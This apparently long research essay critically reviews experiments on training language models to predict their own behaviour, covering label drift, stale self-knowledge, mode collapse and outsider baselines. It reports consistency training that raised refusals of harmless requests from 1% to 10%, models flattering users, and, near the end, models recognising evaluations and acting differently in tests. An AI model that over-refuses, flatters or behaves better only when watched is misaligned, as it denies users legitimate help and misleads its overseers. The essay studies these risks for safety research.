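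Even true labels can do harm. Many models describe themselves as better than they are. If a model says that it never flatters users, and this belief restrains it somewhat, then teaching it that it flatters them 40% of the time might remove the restraint. The half-speed example is similar, because each accurate correction lowered the behavior along with the prediction. The documents about aligned AI make this possibility more credible by showing that favorable descriptions can improve conduct, but they don't show that a true, unfavorable number would make it worse.

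Psychologists have found in several settings that asking people whether they will do something can also change their behavior to match their prediction. They call this the self-prophecy effect, and some have recommended it as a way to influence people because it requires only a question. But the effect comes from asking, and people retain the question and their answer in later situations, whereas a language model with fixed weights does not. Self-prediction training changes the weights, and the findings on people offer little guidance about the effects of that change.

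### When behavior should match the description

Some researchers want to train models to behave as they describe themselves. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many failures of language models are inconsistencies between their replies, and that developers should train against these directly. It distinguishes *self-descriptive* objectives, which change what a model says about itself to fit its behavior, from *self-alignment* objectives, which change the behavior to fit what the model says. It supports self-alignment because models often claim good traits that they don't reliably show, so their claims can serve as a training signal that needs little human labelling.

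*Self-CTRL*, by an overlapping group, put both kinds into practice. Llama 3.1 8B described in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, such as those that try to elicit hate speech. In a separate context, it responded to a request from that category. A jury of language models, each told to judge by a different ethical theory, scored how well the response complied with the stated rule. In the full version of the method, the same score multiplies the update to the rule and the update to the response. When the rule and response match, training makes both more likely, as the derivation of the agreement reward assumed.

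In one respect, the implementation pushes the behavior toward the prediction more strongly than the derivation suggests. To save computation, it compares each sampled response with only the most likely rule. In the example with q = r = 0.6, the most likely prediction is "yes", so the expected reward for the behavior is q. The slope of this reward in q is 1, compared with 0.2 when the trainer samples the prediction.

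The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a collection of attempts to obtain harmful answers, fell from 15% to 0.5% when training rewarded only the responses, and to 3.5% when it rewarded both rules and responses. It also fell somewhat when training rewarded only the rules, even though a penalty discouraged the responses from drifting. However, training the responses also raised the refusal rate on harmless everyday requests from 1% to 10%.

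That rate might have gone much higher, because a model that claims to refuse everything and does so is perfectly consistent. To prevent this, the researchers had to add a second judge that penalized refusals the stated rule did not call for, and continue training on ordinary instructions. Without safeguards, models also often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which almost any cautious response satisfies.

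The responses could also come to fit the rules without making the rules more informative. The researchers asked another company's model, Gemini, to predict whether Llama would refuse a request, with and without seeing Llama's rule. They measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the rule provided. Before training, the figure was −0.09, so seeing the rule made Gemini slightly less accurate. Training the rules raised the figure to 0.81. Training only the responses lowered it to −0.29, although the jury found those responses more consistent with the rules. The paper's explanation is that this training mainly changes the responses and does little to improve the rules. Gemini also used the rules to write requests that Llama ought to refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training, 92% after training on the rules and 62% after training on the responses. The paper suggests that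 untrained rules remain vague, so different models may disagree about which requests they rule out, and responses can satisfy a Llama judge without fully matching Gemini's reading of the rules. A high consistency score from a judge that is a copy of the model being trained is therefore weak evidence that anyone else can rely on what the model says.

Self-alignment training is still reasonable when the model's description of its behavior is a commitment. Suppose a developer promises that a model will not help people harass their neighbors, and the model says the same when asked, but it still occasionally writes threatening letters. The statement sets a standard that the model's behavior should meet. Changing the behavior makes the promise true without removing information that anyone needed.

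This training can also worsen a fault that a developer is trying to measure. Suppose a developer asks how often a model approves unsound plans, to find out about a fault it may have, and the model predicts 80% when the true rate is 60%. A reward for agreement can remove the discrepancy by raising the true rate to 80%, which makes the self-report more accurate but the fault worse. The reward depends only on whether the prediction matches the behavior, so a model that predicts it will deceive a user and then does so scores as well as one that predicts honesty and is honest.

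*Position* anticipates part of this. It warns of degenerate solutions and recommends either combining consistency training with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model may drift. It acknowledges that agreement between explanation and observable behavior does not guarantee honesty, but argues that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover more kinds of input, because the model must keep its false account consistent across all of them. That argument is plausible for a model that hides what it does, but less convincing when the model's inaccurate prediction was an innocent mistake that training has turned into a habit.

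A developer therefore has to decide, for each question, whether to treat the model's answer as a commitment it should keep or as a measurement of its behavior. The developer should keep the wording of a commitment fixed and train the behavior to match it, but when the answer is a measurement, the developer must not apply the reward to the behavior. If a developer has trained a model to refuse the requests it says it will refuse, its later accuracy about its refusals shows that the training worked and can no longer serve as evidence of self-knowledge.

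## Whether predictions still fit once training has changed the behavior

Even if a developer who wants a measurement keeps the labels fixed and doesn't reward the behavior, the behavior may still drift. In experiments, models' predictions have sometimes followed the new behavior and sometimes kept describing the model as it was before training, in which case its self-knowledge is *stale*.

### Teaching models about their own yes-bias

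Blandfort and Pawar ran the most direct test, using acquiescence, a bias toward answering "yes". They drew on a collection of yes-or-no questions that Anthropic had language models write, with 151 categories that each cover one behavior. The answer that expresses the behavior is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others.

In a hypothetical category about wanting influence, answering yes to "Would you like more say in people's decisions?" expresses the desire, as does answering no to "Are you content with the say you have?" If a model gives the influence-seeking answer to 70% of the questions where that answer is yes and 40% of those where it is no, its *acquiescence gap* in this category is 30 percentage points. A model that responded only to the content of the questions would have a gap near zero.

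Blandfort and Pawar chose the gap because it differs between models. Models tend to say yes to the same categories of questions, so a model could predict its raw rate of agreement fairly well from general knowledge about AI assistants. The gaps, by contrast, hardly correlate between models.

The researchers trained the models on the rate-prediction questions described earlier, which the paper calls the *rate corpus*. To build it, they sorted the items in each category into clusters by topic and kept the two wordings separate. The training questions didn't name the category, so the models had to infer it from the examples. The predicted gap is the difference between the predicted rates for the two wordings. The researchers tested the models on 40 categories left out of the training set.

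### One round of training and the fixed point

Blandfort and Pawar write a round of this training as a function:

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behavior(M)).

The training procedure G takes the measured behavior of a model M as labels and finetunes the original model M₀ on them. In the first round, M is M₀, and the result is M₁ = G(M₀). For a second round, the experimenter would measure M₁ and finetune a fresh copy of M₀ on those measurements, which gives M₂ = G(M₁). A *fixed point* is a model M* for which G(M*) = M*. Finetuning M₀ on the behavior of M* produces M* again, so the labels accurately describe the model trained on them.

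Starting each round from M₀ can help the labels match the trained model's behavior. Suppose finetuning raises the business model's approval rate by 15 points whatever numbers it learns. The first round uses a label of 60 and ends with an approval rate of 75%. The next round trains a fresh copy of M₀ on a label of 75. This copy also approves 75%, so the label is now correct. If the developer had continued training M₁ instead, its approval rate might have risen to 90%, and the label would again be out of date.

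If the behavior responds to the labels, training can take many rounds to approach a fixed point, as in the earlier example where the approval rate changes by half as much as the prediction.

Blandfort and Pawar report one round for four open-weight models, which they finetuned with low-rank adapters.

| Model | Base self | Tuned self | Tuned vs. target | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.463 | 0.934 | 0.736 | 0.269 |
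| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.761 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.173 | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.042 |

"Base" means before training and "tuned" means after. Drift is how much a model's gap changed, presumably averaged over the categories, so Llama's gap changed by about 27 percentage points and DeepSeek's by about 4. The other columns are correlations across the 40 test categories. Even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.98, because the measured gaps are noisy.

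### Which column describes the old behavior

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Gemma nearly reached a fixed point in one round, while the trained Llama "partly describes the model it used to be". Whether the table supports this depends on what the two middle columns measure.

According to the caption, "tuned self" is how well the trained model predicts its own gap. For the same before-and-after comparison on a related training set, the paper states that the gap is measured again after training, so "tuned self" should be the fit to the behavior after training. The meaning of "tuned vs. target" has to be inferred from the caption's remark that predictions get closer to the training target, which is the original model's recorded behavior, when the behavior changes less.

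On this reading, Llama's predictions fit its new behavior (0.934) much better than its old behavior (0.736). Qwen's self-knowledge is stale, because its predictions fit its old behavior (0.949) better than its new behavior (0.851). Training raised Qwen's score against its old behavior by 0.19, from 0.762 to 0.949, but because its behavior drifted, its score for predicting itself rose by only 0.09.

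The sentence about Llama and its footnote both make more sense if the columns are reversed. According to the footnote, Llama's tuned-self figure is probably too low because it comes from a sample of only 100 items. That caveat fits a score of 0.736 better than one of 0.934. If the columns are reversed, Llama's self-knowledge is out of date, while Qwen's is current.

In both cases, the two models went in opposite directions. The differences are too large to be easily explained by chance. In a rough calculation using Fisher's transformation, which treats the two correlations for each model as independent, Llama's difference is 3.2 standard errors and Qwen's is 2.4.

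The caption also contains the words "tuned vs. base behavior", which could mean that this column compares the new behavior with the old and leaves the predictions out. Llama's predictions would still not be stale. If they correlate at 0.934 with the new behavior, and the new behavior correlates at 0.736 with the old, then their correlation with the old behavior can be at most

0.934 × 0.736 + √((1 − 0.934²)(1 − 0.736²)) ≈ 0.93,

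which is no higher than their correlation with the new. For Qwen, the same calculation allows either result.

### Whether less drift means a better fit

Blandfort and Pawar say that behavioral drift governs convergence. They explain in the caption that predictions come closer to the training target when the behavior changes less. DeepSeek is a clear exception because it drifted the least of the four models but scored lowest against the target. Qwen drifted more than twice as much as Gemma but scored slightly higher. Only Llama fits the pattern, and four models from four different families could not establish a trend anyway.

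The main text instead claims that a model's score against the target and its score against its own new behavior are closer when drift is small. This holds for all four models. The two scores differ by 0.006 for DeepSeek, 0.007 for Gemma, 0.098 for Qwen and 0.198 for Llama, and drift increases in the same order. But this pattern is almost guaranteed. If a model's behavior had not changed at all, any predictions, however bad, would score the same against the old and new behavior. Close scores therefore don't show that the predictions are accurate. DeepSeek's predictions are about equally mediocre against both.

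A high correlation also doesn't show that a model is near a fixed point. If Gemma's gap were 10 points larger than predicted in every category, every prediction would be wrong, but the correlation would not change. Average error in percentage points would be a better test, and Blandfort and Pawar use it elsewhere in their paper.

### What is missing without a control

Llama's 27-point drift is large for training that never showed the model answering a yes-or-no question. But Blandfort and Pawar report no control run on the same amount of data without self-prediction questions. Their two other training sets also use self-prediction, one with questions about how far the model's rate differs from a typical model's and the other with questions about properties of its next response.

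So the drift might come from learning about the yes-bias, from training on thousands of yes-or-no items followed by a number, or from any finetuning of that strength. The format could plausibly affect a bias toward yes, since every training question asks how often the model would answer "Yes". Without the control, we also can't say why Llama drifted six times as much as DeepSeek, or whether a developer would see less drift after finetuning the same model for another purpose.

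The drift column also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the behavior moved toward the predictions. Before training, Llama's predictions correlated with its gaps at only 0.463, so they must have been well off in many categories. If the predictions were self-fulfilling, the gap should have grown in categories where Llama originally predicted too large a gap, and shrunk where it predicted too small a one. Llama's original predictions would then correlate better with its new gaps than with its old ones, but the table doesn't include their correlation with the new gaps.

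If the columns mean what their names suggest, Llama's trained predictions and its new behavior differed from the same labels in similar ways. These final numbers alone don't show whether either followed the other.

### Changing the behavior on purpose

The cause is easier to identify when the experimenters change the behavior themselves. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict its own behavior and finetuned it again on 1,000 responses that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to ordinary prompts. They used another model's responses instead of random ones so that the new behavior would still be sensible and about as complex as the old. The new training data contained no questions about hypothetical behavior.

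They then asked the changed model hypothetical questions about held-out prompts and counted only the prompts on which its response had changed. Its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The figures for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, were similar, at 33.6% and 12.2%.

The size of the effect depended on the property. GPT-4o's predictions of the ethical stance in its response matched the new behavior 76.0% of the time and the old behavior 24.0%. These figures add up to 100% because there were two possible answers and the new behavior differed from the old on every test prompt. For the third character of the response, the figures were 24.9% and 18.3%. On average, Llama 70B's predictions also matched the new behavior more often than the old, by 30.4% to 19.5%, but on one property, which concerned the options offered in the prompt, they matched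 the old behavior 69.6% of the time.

Here the predictions tracked the behavior. The second round of training contained no predictions, and it changed the behavior by training the model on Claude's responses, so the behavior can't have changed to fit the predictions. Tracking of this kind doesn't require much self-knowledge, though, since a model doing the two-step lookup described earlier would report the new letter as soon as its reply changed. The tracking was also far from complete, since on average about 43% of GPT-4o's predictions matched neither the old behavior nor the new.

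Binder and colleagues mention in an appendix that models lost the ability to predict themselves when this second finetuning used more samples. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this effect, but they left these out to keep the experiment simple. The published result therefore comes from a small enough amount of training to preserve the ability. A developer who teaches a model to predict itself and then finetunes it on tens of thousands of other examples can't assume that its predictions will match its changed behavior, or that it will still be able to make them.

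### Introspective coupling

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the model's behavior changes while it is still being trained to predict that behavior. As in their tests with false labels, the model predicts how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed from the prompt. The labels all come from the original model. Guo and colleagues use the term *introspective coupling* for cases where the trained model's predictions still fit its own current behavior better than they fit the original model's behavior.

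Their training minimizes the average of

−log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x)).

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to give the recorded explanation e in reply to the question q. The second term penalizes drift by comparing the current model's probabilities p for its direct answers y to a prompt x with the original model's probabilities p₀. It is zero when they are the same. The penalty's weight, λ, is 1 in the main experiments.

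Guo and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B on each of three tasks. The first used about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with hints. The second used about 25,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the cue was an instruction that presents the story as somebody else's. The third used about 23,000 harmless and harmful requests, and the cue was a statement about the user's role, for example that the user teaches sex education to adults. The model had to predict whether it would refuse or comply without that statement. Before training, with a few worked examples in the prompt, the model got only 14% to 18% of its predictions right across the three tasks.

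The penalty reduced the drift but did not prevent it. On the hint task, the trained model's predictions matched the original model's behavior 78.5% of the time and its own current behavior 88% of the time. The difference comes entirely from questions on which the two versions call for different predictions. On those questions, when the trained model's prediction matched only one version, it matched the current one 79% of the time for hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. Four other models with between 4 and 32 billion weights also showed the effect on the hint task.

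In the refusal experiment, where the result was weaker, the original model's decision to refuse was very stable, and removing the statement about the user's role almost never turned compliance into refusal. The trained model saw so few examples of this change that it never learned to predict it. A model can follow changes in its behavior only if it has learned to give the answer the new behavior requires. This limitation matters because the behaviors developers worry about most are often rare.

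### When fixed labels are enough

Without the penalty, the predictions instead fit the model's original behavior better than its current behavior. During training, the unpenalized model's behavior matched the original's only about 54% of the time, compared with about 86% for the penalized model. A very light penalty, with λ around 0.005, was enough to make the predictions fit the current behavior again.

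Almost all of the unpenalized model's drift was in its answers to questions with the hint. The training examples may explain this, though Guo and colleagues do not test that explanation. In each example, the model sees a hinted question and is trained to write the letter it would choose without the hint. It may therefore learn to write that letter when asked the hinted question directly. If so, the drift is a side effect of these particular labels, and finetuning on other material would not produce it.

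Guo and colleagues propose that coupling needs labels that stay close to the model's *current* behavior throughout training, even if that behavior has changed greatly since training began. The earlier experiment with randomly corrupted labels supports this, since coupling appeared only when enough labels were true of the current model.

Guo and colleagues point out two other results that don't fit their proposal. When they raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, the behavior drifted further from the labels. Their hypothesis implies that the coupling should have weakened. Instead, the predictions fit the current behavior better than the original behavior by a wider margin, although the scores against both fell.

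Low-rank adapters are the other exception. They caused less drift than training all the weights, so the labels stayed more accurate. But with adapters of rank 80 or below, the predictions showed no coupling or fit the original behavior slightly better. Coupling appeared at rank 96 and increased up to rank 256, the highest tested. Binder and colleagues used an adapter of rank 32 on a Llama model almost nine times the size of Qwen3-8B. The same rank may not have the same effect in a larger model, but a developer who trains a small adapter can't rely on the predictions to update automatically.

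### Whether the behavior moved toward the explanations

A close match between predictions and current behavior could also arise because the behavior moved toward the predictions. Guo and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the new behavior was easier to explain, and found that it was not. The model's answers remained spread over outcomes much as before, and a fresh copy of Qwen that learned from the trained model's behavior and explanations correctly predicted that model's behavior only 78.5% of the time.

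However, a model's behavior could move toward its own predictions without becoming easier for another model to explain. Suppose the business model wrongly predicts that it would approve plans for bakeries and then starts approving them. Its self-predictions improve, but its decisions on bakery plans are no easier for another model to explain than its decisions on other plans. So the test with the fresh copy doesn't rule out self-fulfilling consistency.

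The earlier experiment with Llama's labels also leaves open whether Qwen's behavior moved toward its own predictions. Qwen did not begin to behave like Llama, but its predictions differed from Llama's labels.

Guo and colleagues also looked for internal computation shared between answering and predicting. They took pairs of hinted questions that the model answered differently, copied its internal activity at one position from one question to the other, and measured how this affected both its answer and its prediction about the hint. Positions where copying strongly affected the answer also tended to be those where it strongly affected the prediction. The correlation across positions was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 for the untrained model. For the answer *without* the hint, which the model has to predict, the relationship was weaker and appeared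 in only one of the two copying directions.

If the same internal activity determines both the answer and the prediction, a change to that activity alters both. That would help explain how fixed labels could teach a model to report behavior that the labels don't describe. For the same reason, finetuning meant to change the predictions could also change the answers. The copying experiment shows that the two are linked after training, but it doesn't show which one changed the other during training.

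Stronger evidence that predictions track behavior comes from runs in which other training data changed the behavior. Guo and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about an invented science, such as how to classify a "sorvian crystal", about which a model could have no prior knowledge. They trained Qwen on the answers to some of these questions while also training it to make predictions about ordinary questions. None of the training predictions concerned invented questions. Afterwards, Qwen correctly predicted its answers to 90.5% of the invented questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. A version that had only the prediction training did no better than chance at predicting this model's answers. The answers to the trained questions came from the added data, so they didn't change to match the predictions. Memorization could explain Qwen's success on those questions but not on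 the new ones, which had no correct answer and on which its choices were close to random.

Guo and colleagues also mixed prediction training with more realistic material. For hints, they used either real chat logs or unusually warm replies, which are known to make models more sycophantic. For refusals, they used either web text or blunt refusals of harmful requests. The behavior drifted in all four combinations despite the penalty. Each time, the model's predictions fit its new behavior better than they fit its original behavior. They also fit the new behavior better than predictions from a model with only the prediction training. The researchers suggest that developers could use such predictions to notice unintended changes during later training without collecting new labels.

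In each run, however, the penalty and the predictions covered only one kind of question, and behavior can change on others. The version trained on refusal predictions and web text lost 6.7 points on a test of common misconceptions and about 5 points on grade-school mathematics. The web text may have caused these losses, but whatever the cause, predictions about refusals alone would not have shown them.

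### Following a change, missing it or causing it

Tracking has the best support of the three possibilities. When Binder and colleagues, and also Guo and colleagues, changed a model's behavior with other training data, its predictions about single prompts tended to change in the same direction. This makes sense because a model can compute such a prediction from its current weights each time someone asks. Predictions of a rate across many situations may be different. If Blandfort and Pawar are right that a model can only memorize such a rate, the memorized number should go out of date when the behavior changes. Qwen's results fit this if the columns in their table mean what their names suggest, but Llama's do not.

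The amount a model's behavior drifts is a poor guide to whether its self-knowledge is out of date. Guo and colleagues found strong coupling at high learning rates, where the behavior changed a lot, and none with small adapters, where it changed less. A developer therefore has to grade the predictions against both the behavior recorded before training and the behavior elicited again afterward, even when the drift is small.

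None of the three studies found self-fulfilling consistency, but they had little chance of finding it. Binder and colleagues left predictions out of the training that changed the behavior, and the clearest of Guo and colleagues' tests used a penalty that held the behavior near its starting point. Blandfort and Pawar's Llama had no such penalty and drifted by 27 points, so it is the most promising place to look. Checking whether its gaps moved toward the predictions it made beforehand requires only the category-level numbers from before and after training. Blandfort and Pawar have released their code and measurements, so this may be possible without training another model.

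## How training can make a model easier for anyone to predict

Training can make a model's answers less varied or more like those of other models. Either change makes the model easier to predict, so its self-prediction score can rise without any gain in self-knowledge.

### Mode collapse

Finetuning sometimes makes a model give the same few answers almost every time, which researchers call *mode collapse*. For example, a model might get 100 prompts that each lead it to name an animal. Before training, it answers "cat" to 60 of them, "bear" to 30 and "bat" to 10. After training, it answers "cat" to 90, "bear" to 8 and "bat" to 2, so the entropy of its answers falls from about 1.3 bits to 0.5.

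Someone who always guesses that the second character will be "a" is right on 70 prompts before training and 92 afterward. A model that always predicts "a" improves by the same 22 prompts without using any self-knowledge.

Binder and colleagues considered whether their own results arose because training had made the model easier to predict. They resampled the test prompts so that the answers of the untrained and trained models had similar entropy, or so that always guessing the most common answer worked equally well for both, and their results held.

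In the animal example, 20 of the 100 prompts would be enough for this adjustment. If the experimenter keeps 12 prompts that the trained model answers with "cat", 6 with "bear" and 2 with "bat", the answers have the same proportions as before training. The guesser and the model that always predicts "a" are both right on 14 of the 20, or 70%. A model that can predict which prompts it will answer with "bear" still does better.

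The adjustment applies when comparing a model before and after self-prediction training. It isn't needed when comparing the model with a second model, because both are predicting the same model's answers. If Llama answered "cat" to everything, GPT-4o could learn this as easily as Llama could, and the gap between their scores would close. Uniform behavior therefore can't explain why Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o did.

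Matching the entropy also doesn't detect whether a model has become more typical. Suppose the model first answers "bear" to 60 of 100 prompts and "cat" to 30, and training reverses these numbers. The entropy is the same, and the most common answer still accounts for 60% of the prompts. But if most other models favor "cat", an outsider who knows only this and always guesses "cat" improves from 30% to 60% accuracy.

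### Subtracting an outsider's gain

Blandfort and Pawar check for this with the outside predictor described earlier, which uses the average measured behavior of other models. Finetuning Llama doesn't change these predictions, so if they fit Llama better afterward, Llama's behavior must have become more like the average.

They applied this check to DiscrimEval, which tests whether a model's decisions about people depend on demographic details. The model reports its own tendencies for different combinations of decision and demographic group, and the score is the correlation between these reports and its measured behavior. None of the finetuning covered this test. Some models had learned to predict how often they would answer yes to questions of a given kind. Others had learned to predict how many more or fewer times they would answer yes than a typical model, with labels such as −17. These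 relative labels leave out whatever the model has in common with other models.

The table gives the change in correlation after finetuning, and the remainder is the model's gain minus the outsider's.

| Model and what it learned to predict | Gain in self-report | Gain in outside predictor | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rates | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Gemma, rates | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
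| Qwen, rates | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek, rates | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |
| Gemma, differences from a typical model | +0.635 | +0.232 | +0.403 |
| Llama, differences from a typical model | +0.135 | +0.027 | +0.108 |
| DeepSeek, differences from a typical model | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 |

Three of the four models became more typical, and DeepSeek became less so. When Llama learned to predict rates, the outsider gained more than half as much as Llama did. For Gemma, the outsider gained less than a third as much as the model did.

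Blandfort and Pawar also finetuned Llama with Binder's recipe. On DiscrimEval, the remainder was essentially zero, and they attribute the whole gain to increased predictability. This doesn't contradict Binder's findings, which concern single prompts. On those, Llama's accuracy after the same training was well above 43.2%, the score for always guessing the most common answer.

### Why the remainder is hard to interpret

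A positive remainder doesn't guarantee that a model has learned about itself. Before training, Gemma's self-reports on DiscrimEval scored 0.00, the score that Blandfort and Pawar assign to a model that gives the same number every time. If Gemma was doing that, its score could have risen just because it started giving different numbers for different cases, even if those numbers described AI models in general.

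Suppose a model's self-report score rises from 0 to 0.40 while the outsider's score rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Subtracting the outsider's gain from the model's gain leaves 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. But suppose the trained model's reports also correlate at 0.67 with the outsider's predictions. If the reports contained no other information about the behavior, they would correlate with it at about 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.40, which matches the model's actual score. The model has learned a rough version of the average, but the subtraction counts 0.30 of its 0.40 gain as self-knowledge.

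A *partial correlation* would avoid this mistake, because it measures what the self-reports add to the outsider's predictions. Blandfort and Pawar use it for models without self-prediction training, whose direct self-reports added 0.04 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.14). For the finetuned models, they report the simple subtraction.

Equal changes in correlation also don't represent equal improvements. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the share of variance that a predictor explains from 1% to 4%, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 64% to 81%. Subtracting the outsider's gain from the model's is therefore misleading if the two start from very different scores.

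Heavy drift makes the remainder even harder to interpret. If a model's behavior moves away from the average, the outsider's score falls, and subtracting this negative change increases the remainder. In DeepSeek's first row, 0.095 of the 0.135 comes from the drop in the outsider's score and would be there even if DeepSeek's self-reports had not improved.

Llama is a more extreme case. After it learned to predict its differences from a typical model, the outsider's correlation fell from +0.70 to +0.53 on another evaluation, apparently the one for sycophancy. Llama's own reports about sycophancy improved from 0.00 to +0.33, so subtracting the outsider's change would leave a remainder of about 0.50, more than any in the table. Blandfort and Pawar call this remainder uninterpretable. The outsider's correlation may have fallen because Llama had acquired distinctive habits, which it might or might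 not know about, or because finetuning had made its behavior erratic.

The measurements are also doubtful for some models. A companion table in the paper marks Llama's and Qwen's behavior on DiscrimEval as too unreliable to score, but the subtraction still uses it. The zero remainder for Binder's recipe also comes from Llama on DiscrimEval, so it is probably doubtful too. Without Llama and Qwen, the remaining results are two positive ones for Gemma, and one positive and one slightly negative for DeepSeek.

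Gemma's improvement is therefore the best evidence in the table that training taught a model something specific about itself, but the improvement didn't extend to every evaluation. After Gemma learned to predict rates, the correlation for its self-reports about sycophancy fell from −0.11 to −0.34.

### Networks that predict their own internal activity

Earlier research on much smaller neural networks suggests one way that self-prediction could simplify a model. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict their own *activations*, the numbers that a network computes internally on the way to an answer. The training minimized

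w_c L_c + (w_s / n) ‖â − a‖².

Here L_c is the error on the classification task, a is the list of n activations and â is the network's prediction of them. The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. Both â and a depend on the network's parameters, so training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by changing the activations.

If a network predicts a single activation a as w × a, the prediction error is (w − 1)²a². When a is 2 and w is 0.5, the network predicts 1 and the error is 1. Training can remove the error by raising w to 1, which copies the activation exactly, or by shrinking a to 0, which makes the prediction correct for any w. Unless w is exactly 1, training pushes a toward 0 at least slightly.

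Premakumar and colleagues measured the complexity of the trained networks in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since many weights near zero mean the network makes little use of some of its inputs. The second was the *real log canonical threshold*, which can be read as the number of parameters the network effectively uses. It is low when many small changes to the trained weights barely affect the error. Before measuring, they removed the outputs that predicted activations, so that all the networks they compared had the same structure.

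The tasks were recognizing handwritten digits, sorting small color photographs into ten categories, and judging whether film reviews were positive. On all three, networks that predicted their own activations scored lower on both measures than networks that did not. Giving self-prediction more weight usually made the networks even simpler. Accuracy on the classification task barely changed in most cases and rose slightly for film reviews. The smallest networks trained on digits failed to learn the task properly when self-prediction had too much weight.

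These results don't establish that a self-model caused the simplification. One commenter on *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers' online summary, pointed out that a network could always guess zero while training made its activations smaller, which would amount to an ordinary penalty on large activations. The researchers replied that the pressure in their method also depends on how the activations vary together, but agreed that a direct comparison with such a penalty would be worthwhile. Another commenter suggested that the extra task had used up spare capacity in networks that were too large for the problem. If so, a different demanding task might have had the same effect.

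### Whether outsiders benefit

Premakumar and colleagues argued that networks that model themselves should be easier for others to model, but they didn't test this. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested it in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, using image classifiers with an attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of an image influences the result. Some of the networks also learned to predict their own attention.

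A second network then had to distinguish genuine records of the first network's attention from scrambled ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the first network had learned to predict its own attention, the second was right 71% or 81% of the time, depending on whether the second had also had this training. When the first network had not, the second was right only 53% or 55% of the time. Networks with and without this training classified images about equally well.

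Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks color an image together, with a penalty for coloring the same pixels. Pairs earned an average reward of 2.04 when both networks predicted their own attention, compared with 1.76 when neither did. In mixed pairs, the network without self-prediction colored more pixels as training went on, which suggests that it had learned to anticipate its partner.

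However, the self-predicting networks also had an extra component that switched off some of their attention, and the attention was recorded after this step. It may have been easier to recognize because it was sparser. Testing a network with the same component but no training in self-prediction would have separated the two explanations.

### Related objectives in language models

Nobody seems to have repeated these complexity measurements on a language model, but some language models have training objectives with a similar structure. In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025), one part of the objective makes a model's internal states easier to predict from earlier ones, and another requires them to retain enough information to predict the next piece of text. Together, the two parts limit how much information the states contain.

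Without that second requirement, the states could collapse. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the error in predicting the internal state disappears but the model can no longer use the preceding words and can predict text only from overall word frequencies.

The method in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) guards against collapse in another way. A language model learns to predict its next internal state, but training treats the true state as a fixed target, so it can reduce the error only by changing the prediction, not by simplifying the target directly. Training can still affect later states indirectly, because it changes the parameters that produce them.

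Self-prediction training on recorded labels lacks the pressure that simplified the small classifiers, because the labels stay fixed when the model's behavior changes. Rewarding the model for agreement with its current behavior does create a similar pressure. Llama, Gemma and Qwen probably came to behave more typically for another reason, and any finetuning of that strength might have the same effect.

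### Whether more predictable behavior is harmful

*self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* presents greater predictability as a safety benefit, because people could more easily anticipate what a model will do and perhaps interpret how it works. This benefit is plausible for a model that a developer intends to deploy after the training. If a customer-service model treats identical refund requests identically, a few tests reveal its policy, and later departures from it are easy to notice.

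But a predictable policy can still be a bad one, as with the model that approves every business plan. Typical behavior isn't necessarily good either. Blandfort and Pawar report that how often a model abandons correct answers under pressure varies by subject, and correlates at +0.67 with the average for other models. A model that becomes more typical may therefore give in on the same subjects as the others.

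The change is more clearly harmful when a developer trains a copy only to learn about the original. Suppose the original gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 conversations about medication. Training makes the copy always give its most common reply, which is safe, so the copy correctly predicts that it will never give dangerous advice. That prediction is false of the original, which users are still talking to.

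## Whether self-prediction training teaches a model to recognize evaluations

Self-prediction training could improve a model's *evaluation awareness*, its ability to tell when someone is testing it. This could make the model more likely to behave differently in tests than with real users. If it does, its self-predictions can match its test results perfectly and still mislead a developer.

Evaluation awareness is different from self-knowledge and from acting differently during a test, though the three are easy to confuse. A model that reviews business plans might correctly predict that it approves 60% of them without detecting that it is being tested. It might also identify a plan as probably made up by an examiner and still review it in the usual way. The test result becomes misleading only if the model then reviews that plan more strictly than it would a real user's.

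*Me, Myself, and AI*, the 2024 paper that introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, treats self-knowledge and test recognition as separate abilities. The dataset has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some test whether a model can predict its own behavior, and others test whether it can tell if a prompt comes from an internal evaluation or from real-world deployment. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, uses the term *metagaming* for any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. It distinguishes this from the narrower question of whether a model acts better because it knows it is in an alignment test.

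### The argument for a risk

Binder and colleagues raised this concern about their own method. A company might try to limit what a model knows about its tests so that the model can't game them. But a model with detailed knowledge of what it knows and how it tends to behave might still make plausible guesses about the tests.

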